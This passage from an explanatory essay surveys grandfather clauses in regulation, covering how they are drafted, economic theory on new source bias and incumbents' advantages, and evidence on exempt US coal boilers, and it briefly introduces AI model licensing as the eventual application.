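# Grandfather clauses in regulated industries: their effects on incumbents and entrants, and their lessons for licensing AI models

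## What a grandfather clause is and how one is written

A grandfather clause exempts those already active in a field, or things already in use, from a new rule that applies to newcomers. Whatever the clause covers has exempt status. Legislators have put such clauses into building codes and into laws on pollution, drugs, banking and professional licensing. An incumbent is a firm already operating when the rule takes effect, and an entrant is one that enters, or wants to enter, afterwards.

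In 1972 the New Orleans city council banned food pushcarts from the French Quarter, the city's historic tourist district, except during Mardi Gras. A grandfather clause spared vendors who had "continuously operated the same business" there for at least eight years before 1 January 1972. Only a hot dog seller and an ice cream seller qualified, and both had worked in the Quarter for at least twenty years. Nancy Dukes, who also sold hot dogs there but had started only a year or two before, had to leave. She sued, but in *New Orleans v. Dukes* (1976) the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against her, holding that the city could reasonably suppose that newer businesses depended less on being allowed to stay.

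The name comes from the American South, where several states after 1890 set literacy tests to keep black men from voting. They exempted any man who had been entitled to vote before black men gained that right, along with his descendants. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down Oklahoma's version in *Guinn v. United States* (1915). By 1919 an engineering magazine was using the phrase for the licensing of engineers, according to the Wordorigins entry *grandfather clause* (2022).

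A law that licensed artificial intelligence would have to deal with the models already in use. Under a licensing regime, an activity or a release is unlawful until an authority approves it, as with a new medicine. The obvious candidates for licensing are frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Some developers keep their models on their own servers and sell access, so they can still change or withdraw them. Others publish a model's weights, the billions of numbers set in training that determine how it behaves. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

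### The five drafting choices

A grandfather clause has to specify what it exempts, which may be a business, an installation, a product or an activity. In New Orleans, it was a vendor's business. Under the US Clean Air Act, the exemption applies to an existing installation, such as a power plant, so a utility that builds a second plant gets no exemption for it by owning the first. *Transition Policy in Environmental Law* (Huber, 2011), which surveys how American environmental law treats what already exists, gives lawnmowers as an example of an exempt product. Emission standards apply to new mowers, and owners of old ones may use them until they wear out. Congress protected an activity when it made part of New Mexico a wilderness area but let established ranchers continue grazing cattle there.

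This choice also determines who counts as an entrant. Huber points out that the makers of existing chemicals will often be the makers of new ones too. Under an exemption for products, such a company is an incumbent for its existing chemicals and an entrant for its new ones. An exemption for firms would cover both.

The cut-off date is the date by which a firm, product or installation must have existed to escape the rule. Drafters often set it in the past, because a future date encourages people to rush to get in before it. The Fifth Circuit's ruling in *Nancy Dukes v. the City of New Orleans* (1974), which the Supreme Court reversed, mentions a 1933 Maine law that entitled road carriers to a certificate if they had been operating since 1 March 1932. *Billboards and Big Utilities* (Varadarajan, 2003) describes a milder device in the Clean Air Act. A plant counts as new if construction began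 after the regulator *proposed* the standard for its type, even though the final standard may come much later, so owners can't use the time in between to start building under the old terms.

The modification trigger is the kind of change that ends exempt status. For power plants, it is a physical or operational change that raises emissions, but the regulator excludes "routine maintenance, repair and replacement". Without this exclusion, fixing one leaky pipe could have made an old plant count as new. Owners and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) have fought for decades over which work is routine. Huber argues that a trigger leaves the timing partly up to the owner, which makes it easy to agree on but also easy to avoid indefinitely.

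Other triggers are less open to dispute. A 1987 ordinance in Berkeley, California, requires energy and water improvements when an owner sells a home or does renovations worth $50,000 or more. A regulator's decision can also be the trigger. Existing hazardous waste sites in the United States kept a lenient "interim status" until the EPA ruled on their permit applications. The EPA received thousands of applications, so interim status lasted for years.

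A drafter can also limit an exempt business's growth and sale, as zoning authorities have long done. When a council zones a street for houses, a shop already there becomes a "nonconforming use", which is lawful but doesn't fit the new zoning. Varadarajan lists the usual restrictions: no extensive rebuilding after a fire, no reopening after a long closure, and no switch to another nonconforming trade. Courts have generally allowed the shop to serve more customers as demand grows, and the air pollution rules contain a similar allowance for power plants that burn more coal to meet demand for electricity. Exempt status becomes an asset with a price if buyers inherit it; otherwise, exemptions disappear as businesses change hands.

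Drafters must also choose whether the exemption ends. Zoning officials at first expected nonconforming uses to disappear on their own, but many prospered, partly because zoning kept out new competitors. Cities then turned to amortization, which gives the owner a fixed time to earn back the investment before complying or closing. The periods run from a few months for some billboards to fifty or sixty years for very substantial structures, and most American courts have accepted them where the time allowed was reasonable. A 1998 Senate bill would have given old power plants ten years, but it failed.

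| Clause | Attaches to | Cut-off date | Modification trigger | Growth and sale | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Emissions:** new source standards, US Clean Air Act (1970, amended 1977) | Installation | Construction began before the regulator proposed the standard | Major modification that raises emissions | Output may rise with demand; sale changes nothing | No end date |
| **Pharmaceuticals:** exemption from "new drug" review, US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (1938) | Product | On the market before 25 June 1938 | New claims on the label about conditions of use | No cap on volume | No end date |
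| **Telecommunications:** US broadcasting rule against owning a newspaper and a station in the same town (1975) | Firm (its pair of holdings) | Pair in common ownership when the rule came in | None apart from sale | Owner could not sell the pair to a single buyer | On sale; a few owners had to break up their pairs by 1980 |
| **Banking:** "nonbank banks", US Competitive Equality Banking Act (1987) | Firm (the parent company) | Parent controlled the bank on 5 March 1987 | Bank takes up a new kind of business | Assets could at first grow only 7% a year; a buyer did not inherit the exemption | No end date |

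A nonbank bank took demand deposits or made commercial loans, but not both, which had kept its owner, often a retailer or an industrial company, outside the law on bank ownership. The broadcasting and banking clauses tie the privilege to an owner, so fewer businesses are exempt after each sale. The exemptions for power plants and old drugs don't shrink in this way, and last as long as somebody finds it worthwhile to keep the plant or drug unchanged.

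### Three arrangements that resemble it

A transition period gives incumbents a fixed time to meet the new rule, after which the same rule binds everyone. American owners of existing underground storage tanks, for instance, had until 22 December 1998 to upgrade or close them, and anyone who ran a substandard tank after that risked a fine of up to $11,000 a day. Huber reports an official estimate that more than a quarter of tanks still fell short of the rules some years later. A grandfather clause with an end date is similar to a transition period, and the difference may be whether owners believe the exemption will end on that date.

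An exemption for small firms depends on size. An entrant can claim it on its first day and an incumbent can lose it by growing, so if anything it favours newcomers.

In emissions trading, "grandfathering" has a different meaning. The government caps total emissions, issues permits that add up to the cap and lets firms trade them. Grandfathering means giving out the permits free, in proportion to past emissions, instead of auctioning them. This favours incumbents, because entrants have to buy their permits, but it exempts nobody. For each further tonne it emits, an old plant uses up a permit it could have sold, so it has the same reason to cut emissions as a new plant. Costello and Grainger show that firms that expect such a scheme have a strong incentive to overproduce beforehand to enlarge their claim. Some scholars use the word more broadly. The review article *Grandfathering* (2019) applies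 it to any preference based on prior use, including both free permits and exemptions, so a finding about "grandfathering" may concern either.

### Why legislators adopt such clauses

Reliance was the winning argument in New Orleans. People invest under the existing law, and it seems wrong for the state to ruin their investment afterwards. The US Constitution gives this argument some legal weight, because it requires the government to pay for private property that it takes. But owners rarely win on this basis. In a sample of cases that Huber cites, they won only 9.8% of their claims that a regulation amounted to a taking. It is also hard to decide where the principle should stop. If it protects a firm that has built a factory, it arguably should protect a firm that has only drawn up the plans. The principle also rewards owners who made no effort to anticipate changes in the law.

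The argument from cost seems sturdier to me than that, a reader might say, and the economists largely agree.

Stavins (2005), in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, notes that fitting pollution controls while a plant is under construction is usually cheaper than adding them later. Shavell (2008), in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, adds that whoever complied with the old rule has already achieved part of the new rule's purpose. Suppose the old rule required a filter that catches 80 of every 100 tonnes of soot, and the new rule requires one that catches 95. A new plant has to buy a filter anyway, so the stricter rule costs it only the difference in price. An old plant must buy a whole second filter to catch 15 more tonnes. This reasoning is much weaker where there was no earlier rule and incumbents have so far done nothing.

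Changing the rules for firms already in an industry looks unfair to them, but as Stavins observes, exempting them also seems unfair to entrants, who must meet the stricter standard.

The remaining reason for exempting incumbents is political. Incumbents are organised and know what they stand to lose, while many of the entrants do not exist yet. An exemption quiets incumbents' opposition and gives them a reason to support the new rule, since their future competitors will bear a cost that they escape. Huber describes environmental groups accepting such terms in order to get any law at all. The original voting clauses worked in much the same way. The law professor Michael Klarman, in Texas Public Radio's *The Racial History Of The 'Grandfather Clause'*, calls them "politically necessary", because poor whites would otherwise have fought the literacy tests. Huber thinks politics best explains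 why such relief is so common and so generous. If that is right, we should expect the typical exemption to go further than the savings on refitting would justify.

The main complaint about grandfather clauses is that they encourage owners to run old plants longer and delay replacing them, because only new plants bear the cost of the rule. Economists call this new source bias. In 1970, American legislators assumed that power plants would retire after thirty or forty years, but many owners found it cheaper to keep them running. Stavins argues that because old plants tend to be dirtier, pollution can temporarily be higher than it would be without the rule. Nash and Revesz (2007), in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, accept that some exemptions are desirable but conclude that fairness cannot justify exemptions that lack significant limits.

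### The effect of the exemption and the effect of the rule

Stavins compares a rule that exempts existing plants with an equivalent rule that binds everyone, and also with no rule. The two comparisons can give very different results, as an invented example of ten old plants that emit 10 tonnes each shows. With no rule, the owners replace five of them with modern plants that emit 6 tonnes each, for a total of 80 tonnes. Under a strict rule for all, every plant emits 2 tonnes, for a total of 20. Under the same rule with an exemption for old plants, the owners replace only two because new ones are expensive to build, and the total is 84.

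The rule alone would have cut emissions by 60 tonnes, but the exemption added 64 back. A researcher who compares places that have this law with places that have none will therefore find 84 tonnes against 80, and may conclude that the law hardly mattered. Comparing exempt plants with new ones is also misleading. Exempt plants emit 10 tonnes and new ones emit 2, but half of that gap comes from better technology, since a modern plant would have emitted only 6 without any rule. Much of the evidence on grandfather clauses mixes the effects of the rule and the exemption, because legislators usually enact them together and nobody observes either alone.

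The same problem arises with competition. The Fifth Circuit objected that the New Orleans clause had left one company, Lucky Dogs, with an "apparently unchallengeable monopoly" in hot dogs, but the ban itself had removed Dukes. The Quarter would have had at least two sellers without the ban, and no hot dog carts at all if the ban had contained no exemption. After ruling for Dukes, the judges sent the case back for the trial court to decide whether the whole ordinance was invalid, which would let her return, or only the exemption, which would have closed down Lucky Dogs without helping her.

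## What economic theory predicts for incumbents and entrants

In theory, the effect of an exemption is easy to separate from the effect of the rule it belongs to. The owner of an ageing plant can keep it running or replace it, and the exemption changes the cost of one option.

### Keeping an old plant or building a new one

For each unit of output, a hypothetical old plant costs 50 to run and emits 3 units of pollution. A new plant of a better design would cost 45, including construction, and emit 2. The old plant's 50 excludes construction because the owner has already paid for it and can't get the money back. Pollution controls add 10 to the cost of either plant and halve its emissions.

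| Who must fit controls | Cost of old plant | Cost of new plant | Owner's choice | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50 | 45 | New | 2 |
| Everybody | 60 | 55 | New | 1 |
| New plants only | 50 | 55 | Old | 3 |

A rule that applies to every plant makes the old plant and a new one more expensive by the same amount, so the owner still replaces the old one. If the rule exempts the old plant, the owner keeps it, and emissions are higher than they would be with no rule.

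The choice also depends on the price of the output. Stavins describes the standard model, in which machines need more maintenance each year and an owner keeps a machine until a year's maintenance costs as much as the machine earns in that year. Competition keeps yearly earnings just high enough for a new machine to pay back its purchase price over its life. Suppose maintenance starts at zero and rises steadily by 10 a year, and ignore interest. A machine that costs 45 then has to earn 30 a year, and its owner scraps it after three years. If controls raise the price of a new machine to 80, firms buy fewer of them until output is scarce enough for a machine to earn 40 a year. At that level, an old machine without controls is also worth maintaining for a fourth year.

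The economist Howard Gruenspecht extended this argument in the early 1980s by showing that a stricter standard for new equipment can increase pollution. Suppose lawmakers had chosen weaker controls that cost 4 and cut emissions by a quarter. A new plant would have cost 49, the owner of the exempt plant would have replaced it, and emissions would have been 1.5 instead of 3.

The increase is temporary, because old plants wear out. If the old plant's running cost rises by 1 a year, it stays cheaper than a new one for five years. During that time it emits 1 unit a year more than the plant that would have replaced it without the rule. Its eventual replacement has controls and emits 1 unit a year less than that plant would have, so cumulative pollution matches the no-rule level after ten years and is lower from then on. Gruenspecht estimated a similar pattern for the American car emission standards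 of 1981, which applied only to new cars. Stavins reports his estimates that the standards cut sales of new cars by 2% to 5% over five years, as people kept older ones longer, and that carbon monoxide emissions were about 1% higher than they would otherwise have been for the first four years, but 4.5% lower by 1990. Power plants last much longer than cars, so the period of higher emissions could go on for decades.

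This reasoning assumes that new plants are cleaner even without controls. If the new plant in the example also emitted 3, keeping the old one would miss a chance to cut emissions but would not raise them.

### What exempt status is worth

In the example, nobody will build a new plant until the price reaches 55. The owner of an exempt plant can therefore charge up to 55 and make up to 5 on each unit. Without the rule, new plants would have brought the price down to 45 and the old plant would have closed, so the owner is better off with the rule.

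This margin is only half of the 10 that the owner saves on controls, because the owner spends the other half running an outdated plant. Hsu (2006) criticizes the exemption for American power plants in *What's Old Is New* and values it by the cost of the controls alone. Controls would raise the cost of a 600-megawatt coal plant from about $600 million to $750 million, so Hsu calls the exemption an asset worth at least $150 million. That figure is reasonable for an owner who would otherwise have fitted the controls, but too high for one who would have closed the plant.

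Competition can also shrink the margin. An owner can charge 55 only if buyers want more than the exempt plants can supply. If those plants can meet all the demand and their owners compete, the price falls towards 50. So exempt status is worth most in a growing market, where new plants are needed and the price must cover their cost.

The margin equals the cost of the controls minus the old plant's cost disadvantage, here 10 minus 5. It disappears if repairs raise the old plant's running cost to 55, a better design lowers the cost of a new plant without controls to 40, or the cost of the controls falls to 5. Beyond any of these points, the exemption has no effect because the owner would replace the plant anyway.

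A modification trigger can discourage owners from making old plants more efficient. Suppose an overhaul would cut an old plant's running cost from 50 to 47 but end its exempt status. With controls, the overhauled plant would cost 57, more than a new plant at 55, so the owner doesn't overhaul it. Shavell adds that a trigger based on spending discourages work unrelated to pollution. For example, the owner of a factory close to the spending limit might not build a staff cafeteria.

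### Why incumbents may want the rule

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock showed in 1975 that firms can profit from a limit on their own pollution. In Stavins's account, they start with an industry of identical firms that just cover their costs. The government limits how much each firm may pollute, and the firms can comply only by producing less. The lower output raises the price, and unless the limit is severe, every firm sells above cost.

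Profits like these attract newcomers, who would soon compete them away, so incumbents also need a barrier to entry. A ban on new firms would be hard to get through a legislature, but a tougher standard for new plants is easier to pass, partly because environmental groups often support it.

Rasmusen and Zupan (1991), in *Extending the economic theory of regulation to the form of policy*, explain why an incumbent would prefer a barrier to a subsidy. In their numerical example, a monopolist makes a profit of 8 until ten potential rivals appear. If the government subsidises each unit sold, the rivals collect the subsidy too, and competition drives everyone's profit to zero. The monopolist keeps the 8 if the government instead imposes a high enough cost on the rivals alone. A barrier also costs the government little beyond administration.

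This account assumes that incumbents can organise, but Rasmusen and Zupan concede that in perhaps most markets no group is organised enough. Incumbents also have different interests. A company that plans to expand has to build new plants under the stricter standard, so companies that intend to stay as they are have the most to gain. A law that benefits incumbents may also have passed for other reasons, such as the cost of refitting old plants.

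Exempt owners have reason to keep lobbying after the law takes effect. If controls on new plants cost 15 instead of 10, the margin in the example doubles to 10. A looser modification trigger also helps them, because they can modernise an old plant without losing its exempt status. Hsu argues that the American power industry wanted strict review for newcomers but not for itself. The George W. Bush administration went some way towards this with a rule that generally treated work on a plant as routine if it cost less than 20% of a benchmark. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in 2006. Nash and Revesz accept that the administration's policy encouraged some worthwhile modernisation, but argue that it also discouraged some that would otherwise have happened.

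The custom of sparing incumbents may encourage lobbying at an even earlier stage. Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, points out that firms have more reason to seek a favour if they expect protection when a later government repeals it. Mark Ramseyer and Minoru Nakazato had argued that guaranteed protection would reduce lobbying by saving firms the expense of fighting each repeal. Kaplow replies that they took the original favour as given and so left out the lobbying to obtain it.

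### When sparing incumbents is efficient

Whatever incumbents' motives, the argument for exempting firms that met an earlier rule from a new one depends on how the harm a refit would prevent compares with its cost. In Shavell's example, a firm has already installed a safety device that leaves a 7% risk of an accident. Regulators then learn that an accident would do $700,000 of damage. A better device would cost $20,000 and reduce the risk to 5%. Switching would reduce the expected loss by $14,000 (2% of $700,000), which is less than the new device costs, so the firm should keep the one it has.

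If the damage turns out to be $900,000, the best device costs $22,000 and reduces the risk to 4%. Switching now prevents an expected loss of $27,000, so the firm should switch.

Other costs can reverse these answers. In the $700,000 case, suppose switching also saves the firm $9,000 of upkeep on the old device. The net cost of switching drops to $11,000, less than the $14,000 it saves, so the firm should switch. In the $900,000 case, suppose removing the old device costs $8,000. Switching then costs $30,000 and is no longer worthwhile. But if the factory is about to close for renovation and removal would cost only $1,000, the total is $23,000 and the firm should switch. This lower cost of switching during a renovation is the economic reason for a modification trigger.

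Shavell's argument applies to lasting precautions, such as equipment, building layout or staff training, but does not justify exempting anyone from a rule about conduct. A company that has checked its tanks for leaks once a week can start checking them daily without wasting earlier investment. The argument also weakens with time, as old equipment needs more repairs and the alternatives improve. Shavell therefore doubts that American power plants should have an exemption with no end date.

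There is a further problem if the incumbent could replace the whole plant. Shavell's basic calculation assumes that the firm stays in the business, and compares keeping its present device with installing a better one. The old plant in the earlier example costs 50 to run. If refitting it would cost 20 and each unit of pollution does 12 of harm, a refit would prevent only 18 of harm, so it isn't worth requiring. Yet the old plant costs society 86 for each unit of output, including harm, while a new plant with controls costs 67. The exemption avoids a wasteful refit but also keeps the worse plant open. An end date that owners believed in would avoid the refit and still lead them to replace the plant.

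### Why relief can weaken foresight

Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, argues that uncertainty about government action resembles other business risks. In a later article, Kaplow compares relief from new laws with relief from floods. People who expect the government to cover flood damage build too much on land that floods, and investors who expect an exemption will likewise put too much money into products that may turn out to be harmful.

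Suppose a factory costs 100 to build and will bring in 130 unless its product proves dangerous, in which case new rules would reduce the income to 60. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the expected income is 95, which is less than the cost, so a sensible investor doesn't build. An investor who expects to be exempt from the new rules counts on 130 either way and builds.

If the government does protect investors, Kaplow thinks compensation usually does less damage than an exemption. A manufacturer who is compensated for a banned product stops making it, whereas an exempt manufacturer keeps making it. The exempt manufacturer may even be better off than before, because the ban keeps competitors out.

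Shavell replies that a firm's foresight matters little where a regulator already dictates its equipment. A firm that must install a particular filter can't choose a better one in anticipation of a future rule, and the regulator can allow for the future when setting the standard. This argument is convincing for the choice of filter, but the firm still decided whether to build the factory, and Shavell accepts that exemptions lead too many firms to enter harmful activities. Where no earlier rule existed, firms also chose their own precautions, so Kaplow's objection applies in full.

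They also differ over insurance. Kaplow thinks investors who fear a change in the law can insure against it or spread their money across many companies. Shavell (2014), in *Risk Aversion and the Desirability of Attenuated Legal Change*, answers that such insurance is largely unavailable, because a new law hits all the policyholders at once, and argues that lawmakers should therefore generally make new rules somewhat milder. This seems a good reason to protect a family business whose owners have everything invested in it, but a much weaker reason to protect a large listed company, whose shareholders usually have other investments.

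Kaplow's argument depends on whether the new rule is a good one. If a government bans a useful product by mistake, investors who saw the ban coming will have produced too little of it. Kaplow answers that foresight still helps on average if governments are right more often than wrong. Foresight does not help when a government seizes assets, because investors who fear seizure will stop investing altogether.

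### The rush to qualify

An entrant that builds before the cut-off date becomes an incumbent. In the plant example, a new plant costs 45 if it qualifies for the exemption and 55 if not. Suppose the market won't need another plant for two years, and that having one ready early costs 4 a year for each unit of output. Building now adds 8 for the two early years but saves 10 through the exemption, so the firm builds now. Its plant will emit 2 units for as long as it runs, instead of the 1 that a plant built two years later would have emitted.

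Shavell concludes from this that exemptions are justified less often than the comparison of devices suggests. Regulated firms already expand too much because a firm that meets the standard pays nothing for the harm it still causes, and an exemption makes expansion even cheaper.

A cut-off date in the past prevents a rush to build only if firms did not see the rule coming. A firm that expects both a rule and an exemption can start building before anyone has proposed either. Hsu points out that officials can't tell such a firm from one that invested in good faith. According to Kaplow, the incentive to build early is especially strong if lawmakers delay a rule and also exempt whatever firms build during the delay.

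A rush also makes the evidence harder to interpret. Firms bring projects forward, so construction rises before the cut-off date and falls after it, even if the rule deters nobody in the long run. A researcher who compares the year before with the year after will overestimate the loss of entry. The fall suggests a lasting effect only if it continues past the dates when the early projects would otherwise have been built.

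### How an approval agency can favour early entrants

Under a licensing regime, firms that arrive early can have an advantage even without a grandfather clause. When an agency approves the first products in a market faster than later ones, critics often suspect capture, meaning that the agency serves the firms it regulates. *Protection without Capture* (2004), by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, offers another explanation, using a mathematical model of an agency that decides when to approve a product such as a drug.

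In Carpenter's model, an agency learns about a product gradually and can approve it at any time. Waiting brings more evidence, which lowers the risk that the agency will damage its reputation by approving a harmful product. But waiting also brings complaints from people who want the product. The agency approves the product when avoiding another month of complaints matters more to it than gathering another month of evidence.

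Patients with an untreatable disease press the regulatory agency hard to approve the first drug, but press less hard for the next one once they have it. Suppose a further month of evidence is worth 6 to the agency for either drug, while a month's delay harms it by 10 for the first drug and 3 for the second. The agency then approves the first drug now and keeps studying the second. The first drug's maker faces less competition for a period, although it had no influence over the agency.

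The result depends on how similar the products are. Patients whom the first drug fails will press just as hard for a second one that works for them. Carpenter's explanation also works best if the agency has to learn about each drug separately. When the agency can use evidence on the first drug to judge the second, the later company can get the quicker review. Approval must also be hard to undo, because an agency that could withdraw a product easily and without embarrassment would have less reason to make anyone wait.

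A rule that treats all firms alike may also put newcomers at a disadvantage. Eyal-Cohen (2018), in *The Cost of Inexperience*, argues that established firms already know the rules and influence how officials write them, while new firms have to pay to learn them. So if a market becomes more concentrated after a new rule, an exemption is only one possible cause, and removing it may still leave entrants at a disadvantage.

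### Predictions that data could refute

- Exempt plants should last longer than similar plants under a rule for everybody, and the difference should grow with the cost of controls on new plants. If owners retire exempt plants at the same age however much those controls cost, the replacement model is wrong or the effect is too small to matter.

- Pollution should rise above the level expected with no rule only where new equipment is cleaner even without controls, and the excess should shrink as old equipment wears out. An excess that never shrinks would need another explanation.

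- Where controls are expensive to run, owners should use their exempt plants more and their new plants less. Equal use of both would count against this.

- Exempt firms should become more valuable when investors learn that a strict rule for newcomers will pass, especially in growing markets. If their share prices don't react, either investors expected the rule or the barrier is worth little.

- Companies with no plans to expand should support strict standards for new plants more than companies that intend to build. If both lobby in the same way, the political account loses much of its force.

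- Construction should bunch just before a cut-off date that firms can foresee, and spending on old plants should bunch just below a modification trigger. *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* reports some evidence that the risk of losing exempt status reduced investment in old coal-fired power plants.

- If Carpenter is right, approval should slow down as more substitutes reach the market, whichever company applies. If the agency is captured, speed should depend on the applicant's political influence, and a well-connected company should get quick approval even for the tenth drug of its kind.

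## Emissions standards: comparisons of exempt and regulated sources

The US Clean Air Act of 1970 set federal emission limits for new power plants and left existing ones mainly to the states. A coal boiler, the furnace that makes steam for a power station's turbines, counted as new if its construction began after 1971. A new boiler with a capacity above 73 megawatts could emit no more than 1.2 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million British thermal units of heat from its coal. Sulfur dioxide damages lungs and contributes to acid rain. Owners could meet this limit by burning low-sulfur coal.

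The 1977 amendments to the Act removed that option. New boilers of this size that sold electricity also had to remove up to 90% of the sulfur dioxide their coal would otherwise release. In practice this meant fitting a scrubber, which strips sulfur from the exhaust gas. Bialek, Gregory and colleagues (2022), in *Still your grandfather's boiler*, cite EPA estimates that a scrubber for a 100-megawatt boiler costs $25 million to $150 million to install and $0.8 million to $2 million a year to run.

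The 1977 amendments also introduced New Source Review, which requires owners to get a permit before building or modifying a major source of pollution. In areas that meet national air-quality standards, applicants must use the best available control technology. In areas that don't, they must match the lowest achievable emission rate and usually have to obtain offsetting cuts in pollution. Between 2002 and 2014, permits for new coal boilers took 496 days on average.

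Old boilers stayed exempt unless their owners modified them. Senator Howard Baker expected most of the 200 coal plants that were then more than twenty years old to close within 5 to 20 years. But over 40% of the coal boilers in use in 1977 were still running in 2018.

### The fight over what counts as a modification

An owner who wants to avoid the modification trigger can argue either that work on a plant is routine repair or that it will not raise emissions.

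Routine repair of an exempt plant can be extensive. Bialek and colleagues describe a lawsuit against the utility Duke Energy, in which a company representative admitted that some of its exempt plants were often or always out of service by the late 1980s. Between 1988 and 2000, Duke replaced or redesigned parts of their boilers, at several times the original cost of the whole generating unit. The EPA enforced the modification trigger lightly for long periods, but more actively under Presidents Clinton and Obama. Between 1999 and 2015, investigations of 275 boilers ended in settlements and the loss of exempt status.

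Since a court struck down the Bush administration's 20% rule in 2006, most of the EPA's changes have concerned how owners calculate an increase in emissions. The method dates from 1979, when the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that an owner needs a permit only if net emissions from the whole plant rise. In 1980 the EPA turned this into a two-step test. The owner first calculates whether the project alone would raise emissions significantly. If it would, the owner can subtract reductions elsewhere at the plant, as long as they are creditable and happen at about the same time.

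Suppose a utility plans to add a gas turbine that will emit 300 tons of a pollutant a year and close a coal unit that emits 500. For decades the EPA counted only the 300 tons at the first step, so the utility had to show at the second step that the closure qualified as an offset. A 2018 memo and a 2020 rule let owners count both figures at the first step if the turbine and the closure are part of the same project. The project then counts as a 200-ton reduction, and the owner avoids the second step and its conditions.

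The Biden administration proposed in 2024 that such reductions be legally enforceable, but the EPA withdrew the proposal in July 2025. Environmental groups challenged the 2020 rule and lost on 28 July 2026, in *Environmental Defense Fund v. Environmental Protection Agency*. The case depended partly on the Cumberland coal plant in Tennessee, where the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility, was building two gas turbines without a New Source Review permit. The utility relied on later reductions from coal units that had not yet retired, so the old and new units could run together for a time. The judges upheld the rule but did not rule out challenges to particular projects. They noted that the challengers had not distinguished reductions that come soon after an increase from those that come long after.

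E&E News' *DC Circuit upholds Pruitt-era EPA air permitting policy* reports that industry had sought the change because it believed the permitting rules had kept many facilities from upgrading. Theory predicts that a modification trigger will discourage upgrades in this way. The new method removes some of that discouragement, but makes it easier to expand an old site without modern controls.

Three other recent changes appear in Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *New Source Review*, a running record of policy:

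- In September 2025 the EPA went back to a policy of not "second guessing" an owner's forecast of emissions. It will wait for five or ten years of actual data before it decides whether to take action.

- The same month it stopped treating a plant that had been idle for two years or more as presumptively closed for good. Such a plant can now restart without a permit unless the owner makes a major modification.

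- In May 2026 it proposed letting owners build parts of a plant that do not emit pollution before they have a permit. EPA's *Begin Actual Construction in the New Source Review (NSR) Preconstruction Permitting Program* would apply to new plants as well as major modifications, so entrants would benefit too.

None of these changes redefines routine repair. *Good News on New Source Review*, a July 2026 note from the consultancy ALL4, lists four permitting rules on the EPA's agenda for the year, none of which deals with routine repair. However, industry groups have told the agency what guidance they would like, and ALL4 thinks new guidance on the subject is possible.

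Triggering New Source Review can still be expensive. In February 2026, a federal court in Michigan ordered the utility DTE Energy and three subsidiaries to pay $100 million because their EES Coke plant near Detroit had increased its sulfur dioxide emissions beyond what its permit allowed. The court also ordered DTE to apply for New Source Review permits within 250 days. DTE appealed in March.

### Comparing exempt and regulated coal boilers

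Sylwia Bialek-Gregory, Jack Gregory, Bridget Pals and Richard Revesz produced the most detailed estimate of the exemption's effects, first as a 2022 working paper and then as a revised journal article in 2025. The working paper covers 1,238 boilers at 429 power plants between 1985 and 2017. During that period, 542 of the boilers retired.

The researchers first had to find out which boilers were exempt, because no complete federal record exists. Large boilers that sold electricity to the public were exempt only if their construction had begun before 18 September 1978. Official data gave the year each boiler started operating but not when construction began, so for boilers that started between 1981 and 1988 the researchers asked state agencies and sometimes the power plants. They also assembled a history of state sulfur limits, which vary by county and sometimes by individual boiler. They left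 out California, Ohio, Maine and Pennsylvania because they could not reliably match boilers there to the rules that applied.

In a simple comparison, the exempt boilers ran for fewer hours than the regulated ones, and more of them had closed. The theory predicts the opposite, but exempt boilers are also older and smaller. The researchers therefore used regression to estimate the effect of exemption while holding constant a boiler's age, size and type of owner, its state, the year, state sulfur limits, the price of emission permits, and growth in electricity demand.

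An owner who expects to close a boiler soon may buy low-sulfur coal instead of investing in a scrubber, so the choice of coal partly depends on the retirement date the researchers were trying to explain. They therefore replaced the sulfur content of the coal each plant burned with a prediction based on the coal mined nearby. Because coal is expensive to transport, the sulfur content of nearby coal affects what a plant burns, but it does not depend on the owner's plans.

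Age and exempt status are hard to separate, since nearly every exempt boiler is older than nearly every regulated one. Differences in the rules help a little. New Source Review covered industrial boilers above 29 megawatts only from the mid-1980s and smaller ones only from 1989, so some boilers of similar age had different status. When the researchers limited the analysis to boilers that entered service between 1972 and 1994, they found consistent but smaller effects. They warn that comparing only boilers from around the cut-off date would reveal little about survival, because too few of them had retired.

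Owners can give up exempt status by modernising a boiler, which complicates the comparison because those who do so probably expect to run it for a long time. Moving such boilers into the regulated group would have exaggerated that group's lifespan, so the study classified every boiler by its original status. Owners may also have rushed to start construction before the cut-off date. The researchers think this unlikely because coal plants take so long to plan, but they had too few construction dates to check.

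| Estimated effect of exempt status | Working paper, 2022 | Journal version, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of retirement in a given year | 1.5 percentage points lower | 2.4 percentage points lower |
| Hours of operation a year | 787 more | About 1,150 more |
| Damage from extra sulfur dioxide | $65 billion in 1998, falling to just over $10 billion in 2017 | Up to $2.5 billion a year |

*Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025) describes the drop of 2.4 points as a 60% reduction. That implies a yearly chance of retirement of about 4% without the exemption and 1.6% with it. At those rates, about 72 of every 100 exempt boilers would still be running after twenty years, compared with 44 without the exemption. The extra 1,150 hours a year amount to 48 days of continuous operation.

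The effects in the working paper varied widely by location. They were largest for small, privately owned boilers in areas with clean air and no state sulfur limits, where exempt status added more than 2,500 hours a year. The advantage was smaller under strict state limits and in counties that failed the national air-quality standards. The extra hours were no longer statistically detectable after about 2010, when natural gas became cheaper and new environmental rules were on the way.

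The estimate of extra hours may be too high because power plants compete for the same customers, so exempting one plant can reduce the hours that others run. The same problem affects many comparisons of exempt and regulated sources. Suppose two boilers would each run for 5,000 hours a year if both had to have scrubbers. Exempting the old one makes it cheaper to run, so it runs for 5,500 hours and the new one for 4,500. The difference between them is 1,000 hours, but the old boiler gained only 500 from the exemption, and the new one lost the other 500.

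### From boilers to tonnes of pollution

To estimate the extra pollution, Bialek and colleagues assumed that coal plants would have produced the same amount of electricity without the exemption, with regulated boilers making up any shortfall. The extra emissions then have three parts:

*extra emissions = (extra hours from heavier use + extra hours from later retirement) × (old boilers' emission rate − new boilers' emission rate) + old boilers' total hours × rise in their emission rate*

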